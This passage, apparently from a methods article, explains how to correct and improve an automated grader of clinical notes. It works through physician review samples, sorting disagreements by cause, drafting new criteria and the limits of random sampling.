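A more precise average for each system doesn't guarantee a better ranking. The same method reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but with 100 labels per system it picked the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional sampling. Ordinary error margins can also be too narrow when developers adjust the sample after seeing the first labels. In one such procedure, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time.

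Sampling from each score group in proportion to its size is a sensible default, and Liu and colleagues recommend starting with it. A team can add a separate batch of disputed outputs to find faults in the criteria, and either weight that batch properly in the average or leave it out.

### From reviewers' findings to new criteria

A correction leaves the grader as it was. To improve the grader, someone has to look at the disagreements one by one. In the example, the most useful are the 31 notes that the grader passed and the physicians failed. Suppose a second physician reads them along with the first physician's reasons and sorts them by cause:

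| Cause | Notes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion covers the fault | 14 | Write a new criterion |
| A criterion covers it, but the grader misapplied it | 9 | Reword the criterion or change the grader |
| The second physician thinks the note is acceptable | 8 | Settle the standard before changing anything |

Among the first 14 notes, she finds several that record a plan the doctor mentioned but rejected. One includes a cardiology referral that the doctor had considered and decided against. A criterion that the plan contains only what the doctor and patient decided to do would be better than one about cardiology referrals, which would miss a rejected scan or drug.

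The developers should first check that the grader fails the faulty notes on this criterion and still passes sound ones. They can then apply the criterion to all 10,000 notes and have a physician read some of those that fail, in case the grader also wrongly fails notes whose plans the doctor did adopt. They should also examine the 14 notes on which the grader was too strict, since a criterion may ask for something unnecessary.

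The old correction of 5.7 points no longer applies, because it measured the grader's errors under the old criteria. The developers need a fresh random sample for the new version, because they based the new criteria on the 300 notes.

If the revision works, later reviews will give a more precise estimate. Suppose that in a new sample of 300, the grader wrongly passes 22 notes instead of 31, and everything else stays the same. The grader then overstates the pass rate by 2.7 points instead of 5.7. With the best weight, the standard error falls from 2.07 to 1.89 points, and the 300 reviews give as much precision as about 560 reviews used alone, up from 470.

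The correction can only align the grader's average with the physicians' judgments. If the physicians all overlook wrong doses, the corrected rate counts those notes as good. The correction also requires a random sample. Choi and colleagues show that the verdicts establish little without that assumption: 217 of the 300 reviewed notes passed, but the pass rate for all 10,000 could be anything from 2% to 99%.

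Random sampling makes such extremes very unlikely, but a sample of 300 notes will probably miss an error that occurs in one note in 1,000, such as the inclusion of details from another patient's chart. Ten such notes in 10,000 would change the corrected pass rate by only 0.1 points, but if no physician sees the error, nobody will write a criterion to catch it.
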